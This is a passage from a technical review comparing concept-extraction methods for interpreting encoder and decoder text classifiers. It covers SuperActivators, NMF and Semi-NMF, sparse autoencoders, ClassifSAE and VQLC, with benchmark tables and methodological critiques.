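For their library, Interpreto, Poché and colleagues recommend extracting concepts from the classification token for classification and from every token for text generation. A decoder prompted to classify fits neither case exactly, because it performs classification but has no classification token.

In their worked example of the every-token setting, they took all the token activations at layer 5 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small decoder, for 100 news articles, factorised them into 20 concepts and had GPT-4.1-nano label each concept. The first ten labels include "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References", "Acronym Prefixes" and "Abbreviation Markers". Only one, "Market Focus", resembles a news topic. Most of the others describe what kind of word the token is.

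One would expect this from the choice of activations. An article of 50 tokens contributes 50 rows to the matrix, and these rows vary most in the type of word, since the topic stays the same throughout the article. When only the final token is used, every row comes from the same place in the prompt, so the rows differ by article instead. However, the example is only a demonstration, and a later layer or a larger sample might have given more topics. Poché and colleagues also warn that labels from a language model can be vague and redundant, so the concepts may be more distinct than their labels.

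Token-level detail is useful for a model that writes text, because each token leads to a separate prediction. If the model chooses one label, the scores of many tokens still have to be combined into one.

### The few strongest tokens

In *SuperActivators*, Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of combining the activations of tokens or image patches to detect whether a text or an image contains a concept such as joy, sarcasm or a car. A token or patch with activation hᵢ has the score hᵢ · v, where v is the concept vector.

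Averaging the scores over all tokens can hide a concept that appears only in a short passage. Suppose three tokens in a 60-token comment express joy and score 5 each, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, which is lower than the average for a joyless comment in which every token scores 0.3.

In real activations, most tokens inside a joyful passage scored no higher than some tokens in texts without joy. Only the highest scores were clearly distinct. Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens with these scores SuperActivators. They set a threshold so that only a fraction δ of the validation tokens that belong to the concept score above it. With 1,000 such tokens and δ = 5%, those are the 50 highest-scoring tokens. A new text counts as joyful if at least one of its tokens scores above the threshold. The researchers chose δ and the layer for each concept on validation data, and a δ of 2%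 to 10% was typically best for everyday objects, surfaces and emotions.

Few text datasets mark exactly which words express a concept, so the researchers used GPT-4o to make three. One has 1,446 invented paragraphs, about half of which contain a single sarcastic sentence. Another surrounds real sarcastic tweets from iSarcasm with neutral sentences, and the third does the same with emotional Reddit comments from GoEmotions. The table gives the F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, with concept vectors from linear classifiers. "Always yes" is the score for predicting that every concept is always present.

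| Dataset | Always yes | Random token | Last token | Mean of scores | [CLS] or mean activation | Asking the model | SuperActivators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (text) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| iSarcasm (text) | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| CLEVR (images) | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
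| COCO (images) | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

SuperActivators' largest gains over the best alternative are 0.14, on COCO and Pascal. On text, the gains range from 0.01 for iSarcasm to 0.13 for the invented paragraphs. SuperActivators also do better in CLIP, an image model in which every patch can attend to every other, scoring 0.83 on Pascal compared with 0.74 for CLIP's classification token. The concentration of the signal in a few tokens is therefore not just a side effect of causal attention.

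On two of the three text datasets in the table, the last token does worse than a token picked at random. This doesn't necessarily count against ClassifSAE and VQLC, which both rely on the final token. The last token here is the end of a paragraph, with no question before it and no label to predict next, so there is no particular reason to expect the model to collect evidence of sarcasm there. Neutral text also followed three quarters of the emotional comments, which puts the last token outside the emotional passage.

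The comparison has a further weakness, which a line of algebra brings out. Decoders have no classification token for text, so Goldberg and colleagues use the mean of the token activations in its place. And the mean of the scores equals the score of the mean activation:

(1/n) Σ (hᵢ · v) = ((1/n) Σ hᵢ) · v

The "mean of scores" and "mean activation" columns thus apply the same operation to text. They differ in the concept vector, which comes from single tokens in the first case and from whole-text averages in the second, and possibly in the layer. With vectors from whole-text averages, F1 rises from 0.79 to 0.91 on iSarcasm and from 0.19 to 0.32 on GoEmotions. The last token was scored with vectors trained on tokens in general, not on last tokens specifically. A decoder may well represent "this is sarcastic" and "there was sarcasm earlier" in different directions, and the last-token test would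 then miss the second.

The advantage of SuperActivators on text is also less general than it appears in the table. On iSarcasm, the mean activation scored higher than SuperActivators in ten of the twelve combinations of model and concept vector type. Goldberg and colleagues say these differences are usually within the margin of error, but with an embedding version of Qwen3 and averaged concept vectors, the mean activation scored 0.89 and SuperActivators 0.76. Sarcasm in these posts may be spread over more words, since the best δ on iSarcasm was about 40%. The high score for a random token is consistent with this explanation, but it could also mean that the sarcastic and sincere posts differ in style throughout, because GPT-4o expanded them under different instructions.

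The full method needs labels showing which words express the concept to set its threshold. A simpler version, which keeps the top 2% of tokens in each text (roughly two tokens), needs only labels for whole texts and performs nearly as well.

Goldberg and colleagues also checked where in a text the strongest tokens occur and found no favoured position. They checked position only within the whole text, so these tokens may still tend to come late in the sarcastic sentence, where a decoder has more context. When they collect tokens without the concept, they exclude the neutral parts of sarcastic texts, in case attention has carried traces of the sarcasm there. In a decoder, attention can only carry these traces forwards, so comparing the neutral text before and after the sarcastic sentence in their data would show how much of the sarcasm is retained in later tokens.

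The strongest tokens also help to find the passage that expresses a concept. With Gemma-2-9B on iSarcasm, the attribution method LIME located the sarcastic words with an F1 of 0.76 when its target was the general concept vector, and 0.89 when its target was the average of the text's own strongest activations. However, finding a concept in a text doesn't show that it affected the label. Testing that still requires an ablation, most naturally at the final position.

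### Letting earlier words draw on later ones

Researchers who use decoders to make text embeddings, which represent a text as a vector for purposes such as search, face the same problem with causal attention. One workaround is to repeat the input. Given "The film was not good. The film was not good.", the second "film" comes after the first "not good", so its activation can reflect the negative judgment. Clustering the words of the second copy would restore much of the context that a decoder otherwise lacks. This doubles the length of the input but doesn't change the model's weights.

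But a classifier normally reads each review once, so it never computes the activations from a second copy. A concept found in those activations may reflect something the model can work out on a second reading but doesn't use on the first. A minimum check is whether the labels stay the same when the input is repeated, and a better one is to remove the concept from the normal, single-copy run and see whether the label changes. The choice of layer could matter too, because the model can predict each next word in the second copy by copying it from the first. Last-layer activations may therefore have more to do with copying than with the quality of the film.

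The other workaround is to remove the causal mask, the rule that blocks attention to later tokens. "Film" can then attend to "not good" directly. Because the original weights were trained with the mask, this workaround also retrains the model to use context from both sides. The result is in effect an encoder, so methods that cluster words by their full context apply again.

An explanation of the retrained model may not be faithful to the original, because the two models can give the same labels for different reasons. For example, one might recognise surgeons by mentions of operations and the other partly by the word "he", and comparing their labels would not reveal the difference unless the test included enough female surgeons. Retraining may also change which direction represents a concept, so one cannot simply take a concept vector from the retrained model and ablate it in the original.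 One would have to find the corresponding direction in the original and show that removing it has a similar effect. These problems go away only if the retrained model is itself the classifier that people will use.

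## What has to change when activations can be negative?

Many entries in a decoder's activations will be negative, whichever token the activations come from. This rules out non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which COCKATIEL uses on RoBERTa, unless something else changes. NMF approximates activations by adding up non-negative concept vectors with non-negative coefficients, so the closest it can get to an entry of −1 is 0.

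Convolutional image classifiers usually have non-negative activations because they apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A ResNet, for example, applies one at the end of every block, and averaging over positions keeps the result non-negative. In a Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, where most methods take their activations. No ReLU follows the addition, so the total can contain negative values. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) attributes the negative values to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but GELU's output never falls below about −0.17, so it can't be the main cause. Replacing GELU with ReLU would make the values non-negative at one point inside the layer, but not in the total. BERT and vision Transformers also keep a running total with no ReLU after the addition, so this obstacle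 isn't specific to decoders.

Suppose three texts have the activations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). NMF can't rebuild the third. The table lists several workarounds, with one two-concept solution for each. The SVD figures are rounded.

| Method | Concept vectors | Coefficients for the three texts | Rebuilds all three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip, then NMF | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | No, the third becomes (1, 0) |
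| Shift, then NMF | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1), (0, 2), (1, 0) | Yes, after undoing the shift |
| Semi-NMF | (−1, 2) and (1, −1) | (2, 4), (1, 1), (0, 1) | Yes |
| Semi-NMF or convex NMF | (0, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 2), (1, 0), (0, 1) | Yes |
| SVD | (0.96, −0.29) and (0.29, 0.96) | (1.91, 0.58), (−0.29, 0.96), (1.25, −0.67) | Yes |

### Changing the activations or the model

Clipping means applying a ReLU to the activations after extracting them, as *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) does before running NMF on convolutional image classifiers. This changes nothing if the network already has a ReLU at that point. In the example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which is half of the first activation. The two texts then seem to express the same concept in different amounts, and the information in the −1 is lost. If the classifier's decision depends on whether the second number is below zero,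 the label changes too. Researchers can measure this effect before learning any concepts by running the rest of the model on clipped activations and counting how many predictions stay the same.

Shifting the activations keeps all the information but moves the zero point. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of satellite data, subtracts each dimension's lowest training value before applying NMF. In the example, the lowest second number is −1, so (2, 0) becomes (2, 1) and appears to contain the concept (0, 1), although its second number was zero. Shifting also affects ablation. Removing that concept from the text with activations (0, 1) and undoing the shift gives (0, −1), which replaces the second number with that dimension's lowest training value instead of a neutral one. A single outlier can make this much worse, because it alone sets the minimum.

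The third option is to change the model. For COCKATIEL, Jourdan and colleagues added a ReLU to RoBERTa's classification head before fine-tuning, so the final layer learned to work without negative values. Their claim that the method doesn't require training a new model holds only for classifiers that already have a non-negative layer. To explain a RoBERTa classifier without one, they would have to replace it with a modified version that might make different predictions.

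Adding a ReLU may be little extra trouble for someone who is about to fine-tune a model anyway. The modified RoBERTa reached 95.2% accuracy on the beer reviews, higher than the other methods in the comparison. But the comparison didn't include RoBERTa without the ReLU, so we can't tell from it how much accuracy was lost by adding one.

A prompted decoder has no classification head to modify. Inserting a ReLU between its layers would disrupt the later layers, so the developers would have to retrain the model. They could instead train a new head, with a ReLU, on the frozen decoder's activations. The concepts would then explain the new head's labels, which may differ from those the decoder gives when prompted. The other methods in this section only read the activations, so they work on a frozen decoder.

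### Letting concept vectors take any sign

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, keep the constraint on the coefficients but drop it for the concept vectors. Semi-NMF solves

minimise ‖A − UV‖² subject to U ≥ 0

with A, U and V as before. They derive it from k-means clustering, which is the same problem with a stricter rule: each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so each text belongs to one cluster. Semi-NMF lets a text belong to several clusters, to any non-negative degree.

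The algorithm starts from a k-means solution and alternates between two updates. With the coefficients fixed, the best concept vectors are the ordinary least-squares solution, V = (UᵀU)⁻¹UᵀA. With the concept vectors fixed, it multiplies each coefficient by a factor that can't be negative:

uᵢⱼ ← uᵢⱼ √( [(AVᵀ)⁺ + U(VVᵀ)⁻]ᵢⱼ / [(AVᵀ)⁻ + U(VVᵀ)⁺]ᵢⱼ )

Here M⁺ keeps the positive entries of a matrix M and replaces the rest with zeros, and M⁻ does the same with the absolute values of the negative entries. The error never increases, but the algorithm may converge to a solution that isn't the best.

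Keeping the coefficients non-negative can leave accuracy almost unchanged. On a small matrix with mixed signs, Ding and colleagues found an error of 0.27944 for Semi-NMF and 0.27940 for SVD, which gives the lowest possible error for the same number of concepts.

The explanations are harder to read, though, because concepts can now cancel each other out, which they can't in NMF. With the vectors (0, 1) and (1, −1), the first text in the example has coefficients of 2 and 2, so its second number is 2 − 2 = 0. Both concepts look strongly present, but the second cancels the first's entire effect on the activation.

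Semi-NMF also allows concept vectors that resemble no real activation. In the example, (−1, 2) and (1, −1) rebuild all three texts as well as (0, 1) and (1, −1) do, although no text has a negative first number. Convex NMF rules this out by requiring each concept vector to be a weighted average of actual activations:

V = WA, with W ≥ 0 and each row of W adding up to 1

No average of the three texts' activations can have a first number of −1. The vectors (0, 1) and (1, −1) meet the requirement because they are themselves activations. No other pair meets it and also rebuilds all three texts' activations exactly.

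A weighted average is easier to interpret because we can look up the texts that received the most weight. But it may be harder to ablate cleanly because, like the cluster averages in LACOAT, it can contain a lot besides the intended concept.

Convex NMF also fits less closely. On the same small matrix, its error was 0.30877, about 10% higher than for the other two methods. It needs more computation too, because the algorithm uses a matrix that compares every pair of activations. For the roughly 210,000 words that Dalvi and colleagues clustered in BERT, that matrix would have about 44 billion entries.

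Ding and colleagues also compared the methods on the Wave dataset, which has 5,000 data points in two classes and contains both positive and negative values. They measured how well the resulting clusters matched the classes and how many coefficients were not close to zero. They also tested the effect of first shifting the data to make every entry non-negative.

| Method | Match with classes | Non-zero coefficients | Match after shifting |
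|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 50.2% | – | – |
| Semi-NMF | 59.0% | 97.5% | 50.3% |
| Convex NMF | 57.4% | 48.6% | 53.0% |

Semi-NMF gave nearly every data point some amount of each concept, while convex NMF set about half of the coefficients to zero. Shifting the data removed almost all of Semi-NMF's advantage over k-means. This confirms that shifting can do harm, though the effects may differ in size for activations because the Wave data doesn't come from a neural network.

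Kowal and colleagues chose convex NMF for VTCD (Video Transformer Concept Discovery), which finds concepts in video Transformers. They first group each video's activations into regions that can span several frames, such as a moving object, and average each region into one vector. Convex NMF then finds concepts that recur across videos. Averaging also reduces the computation, because there are far fewer regions than patches. Their main comparison changes how they divide the videos and rank the concepts, so it doesn't show whether convex NMF works better than Semi-NMF.

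### Allowing negative amounts of a concept

SVD, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) don't constrain signs, so an explanation based on them can't simply list what a text contains. SVD gives the third text in the example a coefficient of −0.67 for the second concept. If that concept is "praise", a reader can't tell whether −0.67 means criticism or just less praise than usual. Flipping the signs of the concept's vector and all its coefficients gives an equally good solution, so the sign has no meaning until someone has looked at texts from both ends of the scale.

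One advantage of negative coefficients is that a single direction can represent praise at one end and criticism at the other, whereas Semi-NMF needs a separate concept for each. Semi-NMF may also fail on a new text whose activation lies opposite everything in the training data. In the example, Semi-NMF with (0, 1) and (1, −1) can do no better than rebuild a new activation (−1, 0) as (0, 0), while SVD rebuilds it exactly.

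PCA subtracts the average activation first, so its coefficients measure departures from the average. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out that PCA might therefore treat a dog's head as unimportant for the class "dog" if it appears in every picture of that class. The same could happen to "surgery" if someone applied PCA only to the biographies of surgeons. The paper also describes PCA's coefficients as dense, meaning that most concepts have some weight in every input, and NMF's as moderately sparse. PCA rebuilds the activations more accurately, but earlier work on image classifiers had found NMF's concepts particularly easy to interpret. That interpretability is the main reason to keep the coefficients non-negative even when the activations can be negative.

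ICA looks for statistically independent components. Common implementations begin with PCA, so the k independent components span the same space as the first k principal components. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* confirms that the two methods reconstruct the satellite data equally well, with shares of variance explained that differ by at most 0.001. Recovery accuracy can't distinguish between them because the rest of the model receives practically the same reconstruction from both, but ablation can, because ICA divides the space along different directions from PCA.

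With PCA and ICA, computing the coefficients for a new text takes one matrix multiplication. *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models* (2026) explains that NMF requires solving a small optimisation problem for each text, and the same applies to Semi-NMF. The extra computation matters most when an explanation requires thousands of runs, as in occlusion.

### Sparse autoencoders

A common type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes

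u = ReLU(hE + b) and ĥ = uV + b′

where training sets the matrices E and V and the offsets b and b′. The ReLU keeps the coefficients non-negative, while the concept vectors in V can take any sign. An SAE therefore resembles Semi-NMF, but it computes the coefficients directly from the activation and doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem for each text. It can even reproduce the solution in the example. For an activation (h₁, h₂), the coefficients ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and ReLU(h₁) are (2, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the three texts.

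An SAE would probably not stop at two concepts, because its training favours using few concepts at once and it usually has far more concepts than the activation has dimensions. It could add (1, 0) as a third concept and rebuild (2, 0) from that alone, which avoids the cancellation. This means more concepts to interpret and more training. Researchers train SAEs with the language model frozen (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026), but the training can still take much longer than Semi-NMF. Poché and colleagues' Qwen3-0.6B example with Semi-NMF took under three minutes on a consumer graphics card, including the labels, whereas they warn that large SAEs can take hours.

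### Comparisons on Transformers

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) compared Semi-NMF with SAEs on two frozen decoders, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They factorised the activations of neurons inside a layer and kept only the largest entries in each concept vector, so each concept corresponds to a small group of neurons. Multiplying this vector by the layer's output weights gives the concept's direction in the residual stream.

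Shafran and colleagues first tested whether each concept activates on what it supposedly represents. GPT-4o-mini described each concept from the inputs that activated it most, and the researchers generated five sentences that matched the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the Semi-NMF concepts activated more strongly on the matching sentences. Semi-NMF did about as well as large published SAEs and better than SAEs the researchers had trained on the same data with the same number of concepts.

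The second test was steering, which involves adding a concept to the activations as the model generates text and checking whether the text moves towards that concept. Semi-NMF outperformed both kinds of SAE at every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation of neutral sentences from that of sentences expressing the concept.

Both comparisons with SAEs may unfairly favour Semi-NMF. One used all 100 Semi-NMF concepts but a random 100 from each published SAE. The published SAEs have far more concepts, which are probably narrower and so may be harder to express after the fixed opening "I think that". For the other comparison, the researchers trained their own SAEs, but only on Semi-NMF's small dataset. A language model also judged the results, although its scores agreed well with human scores on 50 examples (a rank correlation of 0.8).

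The steering test also doesn't treat concepts as purely additive. Shafran and colleagues tried each concept vector and its negative and kept the better result, reasoning that some concepts suppress an idea instead of promoting it. One of their experiments on GPT-2 Large shows that a concept can do both. When they amplified the neurons found only in the "Sunday" concept, the model's score for the word "Sunday" rose by 2.6 and its scores for the other six days fell by between 0.4 and 2.0. So a non-negative coefficient guarantees only that the concept is added to the activation, and adding it can still lower the score of a particular output.

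The researchers tested fewer than 500 concepts, so it is unclear whether Semi-NMF would keep its advantage with more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes Semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and notes that systematic comparisons at large scale are still limited. Shafran and colleagues left out PCA and ICA because earlier studies had found them weaker than SAEs at changing a model's output. Semi-NMF and SAEs both keep their coefficients non-negative, so the experiment can't show how much that constraint contributes. Measuring its contribution would require comparing Semi-NMF with SVD on the same decoder activations, with the same number of concepts and the same ablation.

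## How well do the same methods do on encoders and decoders?

Shafran and colleagues tested their concepts only on decoders, so their results can't be used to compare decoders with encoders. Four other studies applied the same methods to both kinds of model, but they measured different things. One checked whether clusters match the class labels, two ablated concepts and recorded how the output changed, and the last tested whether a second model could use the concepts to predict a classifier's answers. Ablation usually has a smaller effect in decoders, but the size of the gap varies too much between tasks and between decoders to summarize in a single figure.

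### Do the clusters match the labels?

In 2024, Yu and colleagues ran LACOAT on film reviews with three fine-tuned encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa) and a prompted decoder, Llama-2-7B-chat. They called a cluster positive or negative if more than 90% of its tokens came from reviews with that label, and mixed otherwise. They checked whether the token that mattered most for a prediction belonged to a cluster of the predicted class. The figures below are for the last layer.

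| Model | Single-class clusters | Most salient token in a cluster of the predicted class | New activation assigned to the right cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78% | 99.25% | 68.24% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 99.27% | 70.83% |
| XLM-R | 94% | 99.08% | 55.30% |
| Llama 2 | 67% | 71.02% | 66.47% |

Llama 2's match rate is 71%, and the other 29% can include salient tokens in mixed clusters as well as those that fell among reviews of the opposite class. Mixed clusters don't always cause mismatches, though. About a fifth of BERT's clusters are mixed, but its most salient token almost never falls in one. That token is always the classification token in BERT's last layer, so the mixed clusters must consist mostly of ordinary words.

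Each cluster gets its class from the true labels of the reviews, but the match is measured against the labels the model predicted. A classifier that makes more mistakes will therefore have a lower match, even if its clusters separate its own predictions perfectly. This could account for some of the difference between the fine-tuned encoders and a decoder that was only prompted.

Choosing another late layer wouldn't help much with Llama 2. Of its 32 layers, the match is 70.63% at layer 20, peaks at 75.64% at layer 24 and falls to about 71% at layers 28 and 32. In BERT, the match jumps from 31.94% at layer 9 to 99.57% at layer 10.

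In the last column of the table, LACOAT's classifier for assigning new activations to clusters works about as well on Llama 2 as on BERT. In the middle of the network, it does much worse on Llama 2, with 61.86% at layer 16 compared with 96.44% at BERT's layer 6. An explanation that follows a word's concept from layer to layer would therefore be less reliable in the decoder.

These results don't show that Llama 2's clusters are worse explanations, since a single-class cluster may provide little information beyond the label. The 2024 study's main ablation experiment doesn't resolve this either, because it covers only RoBERTa.

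### Five methods on seven classifiers

Le Bail and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with two encoders and five decoders. They fine-tuned BERT, DeBERTa-v3, two sizes of Pythia and GPT-J on each of four tasks: news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. For the two largest decoders, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they left the weights unchanged and trained a soft prompt, a set of vectors placed in front of the input. For all the decoders, a numbered list of classes followed each text, and the output was a single digit.

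The researchers compared their own method, ClassifSAE, with ICA, ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept and a plain SAE. Each method was set to extract 20 concepts using one activation per text, taken from the layer just before the classification head in the encoders and from the second-to-last layer in the decoders.

#### How ClassifSAE works

Both SAEs in this study keep the ten largest coefficients for each text and set the rest to zero. Each SAE has twice as many features as the activation has numbers, so BERT's 768 numbers become 1,536 features, far more than the 20 concepts the comparison allows. For the plain SAE, the researchers first trained the autoencoder and then used a logistic regression classifier to pick the features that best predicted the label.

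ClassifSAE makes this selection during training. It reserves a small group of features and trains a single linear layer to predict the model's label, rather than the true one, from that group alone. The layer's errors also change the autoencoder, so information about the label tends to collect in the reserved group while the other features help rebuild the rest of the activation. When testing the method, Le Bail and colleagues set all the other features to zero, so predictions could use only the reserved group.

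Small datasets cause another problem. The autoencoder sees the same texts again and again, and some of its features end up active in a large share of them. Such features also tend to be active together, which makes them poor candidates for distinct concepts. ClassifSAE therefore penalises any feature that is active in more than a chosen fraction γ of a batch:

L_sparse = Σⱼ Σ |zᵢⱼ|, where the inner sum leaves out the T texts with the largest |zᵢⱼ|

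Here zᵢⱼ is the coefficient of feature j for text i, and T is γ times the batch size. For example, if a batch has ten texts and γ is 0.2, T is 2. If a feature has coefficients of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 for four of the texts and zero for the others, the penalty leaves out 0.9 and 0.7 and is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. In the experiments, γ was 0.1 and each batch had 500 texts, so a feature could be active in 50 of them without a penalty.

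The full objective is

L = 0.01 · L_SAE + 1 · L_class + 0.01 · L_sparse

where L_SAE is the reconstruction error with a small correction for features that never activate, and L_class is the error of the linear layer. The researchers tested the two additions separately on the larger Pythia model with news articles. Training the classifier jointly mainly increased the effect of ablating a concept, and the penalty mainly made the concepts more coherent.

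#### How often labels flip

The table gives the average conditional label-flip rate over the four tasks, in per cent.

| Method | BERT | DeBERTa | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B | GPT-J 6B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7 | 33.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 26.2 | 16.4 | 7.3 |
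| Plain SAE | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 17.6 |

HI-Concept, whose training rewards concepts that change the output, has its two highest averages on the encoders. The plain SAE shows the opposite trend, and ClassifSAE shows no clear trend. HI-Concept looks best on BERT, but on Llama 3.1 it flips fewer than half as many labels as either SAE.

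HI-Concept's advantage on encoders comes mostly from one task, as its separate results show:

| Task | BERT | DeBERTa | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B | GPT-J 6B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 53.0 | 81.3 | 7.1 | 20.5 | 33.6 | 31.1 | 12.8 |
| Film reviews | 38.5 | 24.1 | 39.1 | 25.5 | 59.3 | 17.1 | 0.5 |
| Offensive tweets | 1.7 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 12.2 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
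| Tweet sentiment | 25.4 | 18.7 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 14.1 |

Without the news task, the average is 19.9% for the two encoders and 19.8% for the three fine-tuned decoders. Only Mistral (11.5%) and Llama (5.5%), the two models that weren't fine-tuned, remain clearly lower. On film reviews, GPT-J, a decoder, has the highest rate.

The 81.3% for DeBERTa on news may also be less impressive than it looks. The dataset has four equally common topics, and a HI-Concept concept was active in 26% of the articles on average, as one would expect if each concept stood for a topic. Removing that concept would then change the label. Le Bail and colleagues ran each combination with a single random seed, so some of the variation between models could also be chance.

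The rise in the plain SAE's flip rate is more consistent across tasks, but its reconstructions also get worse. On tweet sentiment with Llama 3.1, replacing the activation with its reconstruction changed 29.5% of the labels before any concept was removed. Ablation then flipped another 28.8%, the plain SAE's highest rate. A label that depends on a poor reconstruction may be easier to flip. Leaving out this task lowers the average flip rate to 11.9% for Llama and 0.7% for BERT, so the trend doesn't depend on it.

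ClassifSAE's averages look stable partly because differences between tasks cancel out. On film reviews, its flip rate ranges from 2.1% on GPT-J to 22.3% on Llama 3.1. On news, it stays between 14.3% and 24.3%.

Removing one concept at a time can also underestimate a method whose concepts overlap, because the remaining ones still support the label. Le Bail and colleagues checked this on Pythia 1B with news articles by removing 25%, 50%, 70% and all of the concepts associated with a class. The plain SAE at first lowered accuracy less than the other methods, but it matched ClassifSAE once all the concepts were removed. Its low flip rates on smaller models may therefore come from its concepts being redundant rather than having little effect on the model's predictions.

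#### Recovery, coherence and cost

Le Bail and colleagues also wanted to know whether the texts that activate a concept have anything in common. They turned each text into a vector with a separate model, Sentence-BERT, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts that activate the concept:

coherence of concept j = average of cos(e(s), e(s′)) over pairs s, s′ that activate j

The scores are standardised because texts resemble each other more in some datasets than in others. A score of 0 means the texts are no more alike than random pairs from the dataset, and a score of 0.5 means they are half a standard deviation more alike.

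| Method | Recovery accuracy, BERT / Llama 3.1 | Coherence, BERT / Llama 3.1 | Share of texts that activate a concept, BERT / Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% / 93.6% | 0.01 / 0.04 | 100% / 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% / 89.2% | 0.25 / 0.39 | 38% / 25% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% / 98.3% | 0.18 / 0.10 | 39% / 61% |
| Plain SAE | 97.4% / 88.9% | 0.31 / 0.07 | 20% / 42% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% / 96.4% | 0.45 / 0.37 | 10% / 10% |

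Twenty concepts preserve most of the predictions in both kinds of model, although ICA, ConceptSHAP and the plain SAE lose more of them on Llama 3.1 than on the encoders. The plain SAE's concepts also lose nearly all their coherence on Llama. They can change the label Llama assigns, but the texts that activate a given concept have little in common, so a reader would struggle to say what it stands for. ClassifSAE avoids most of this decline.

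Le Bail and colleagues say that ClassifSAE's concepts are more coherent for every combination of model and task, but their own figures include exceptions. ConceptSHAP has a slightly higher average on Llama 3.1, and the plain SAE scores higher than ClassifSAE on film reviews with BERT and DeBERTa. The film-review scores are hard to interpret because all five methods have almost the same unstandardised similarity, between 0.29 and 0.31. Sentence-BERT compares whole texts, and a long review contains much besides the passage that activates a concept. A concept such as sarcasm could also get a low score because it appears in texts on many subjects.

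A useful concept can help explain a decoder's mistake. For example, Pythia 1B assigned a report on Lithuania's Olympic basketball victory over the United States to "World" instead of "Sports". Three of ClassifSAE's concepts were active. Two were associated with sport, and the third was a "World" concept that responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency. The classifier had apparently learned to associate the agency with world news. HI-Concept's explanation of the same mistake contained no comparable clue.

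The methods also differ in how expensive they become on a large decoder. On news, training took this long on the same graphics card:

| Method | BERT | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 9 min 10 s | 45 min 38 s |
| HI-Concept | 10 min 56 s | 83 min 47 s |
| ClassifSAE | 2 min 34 s | 14 min 8 s |

ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept repeatedly run the part of the model after the chosen layer. In these encoders, that part is only the classification head, but in Llama it includes a full layer. ClassifSAE needs only the saved activations and labels, so its advantage would grow at earlier layers, where the other two methods would have to run more of the model.

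### A codebook of concepts

VQLC, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2026 as a cheaper alternative to LACOAT, learns a codebook of 400 vectors. A small network, the encoder (unrelated to encoder-only models), first maps each activation h to a vector z of the same length. VQLC then replaces z with the nearest codebook vector e, and a second small network tries to rebuild h from e. Only 400 different vectors can pass through this step, so activations that share a codebook vector have to share a reconstruction too. Training minimises

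L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 · ‖z − e‖²

The first term rewards accurate reconstructions, and the second keeps z close to its assigned codebook vector. Each codebook vector is a running average of the activations assigned to it. Suppose a codebook vector is (2, 0) and the same number of activations is assigned to it in every batch. If those activations average (3, 1) in the next batch, the vector moves 1% of the way there, to (2.01, 0.01).

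Codebook entries can easily go unused, because a vector that starts far from all the data never gets any activations, so it never moves. VQLC spreads its initial vectors across the training data, each as far as possible from those already chosen. If an entry still goes unused for 100 training steps, VQLC moves it to an activation that the codebook represents badly.

After training, the researchers average all the encoded activations assigned to each entry to get its concept vector. They then project this vector out of the original activation h. The encoded and original vectors have the same length, but the training objective doesn't force a direction to mean the same thing in both. VQLC's results on the encoders are close to those of LACOAT, which averages original activations, so any mismatch may make little difference there. It could matter more in a decoder, but the researchers didn't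 test whether it does.

#### Memory

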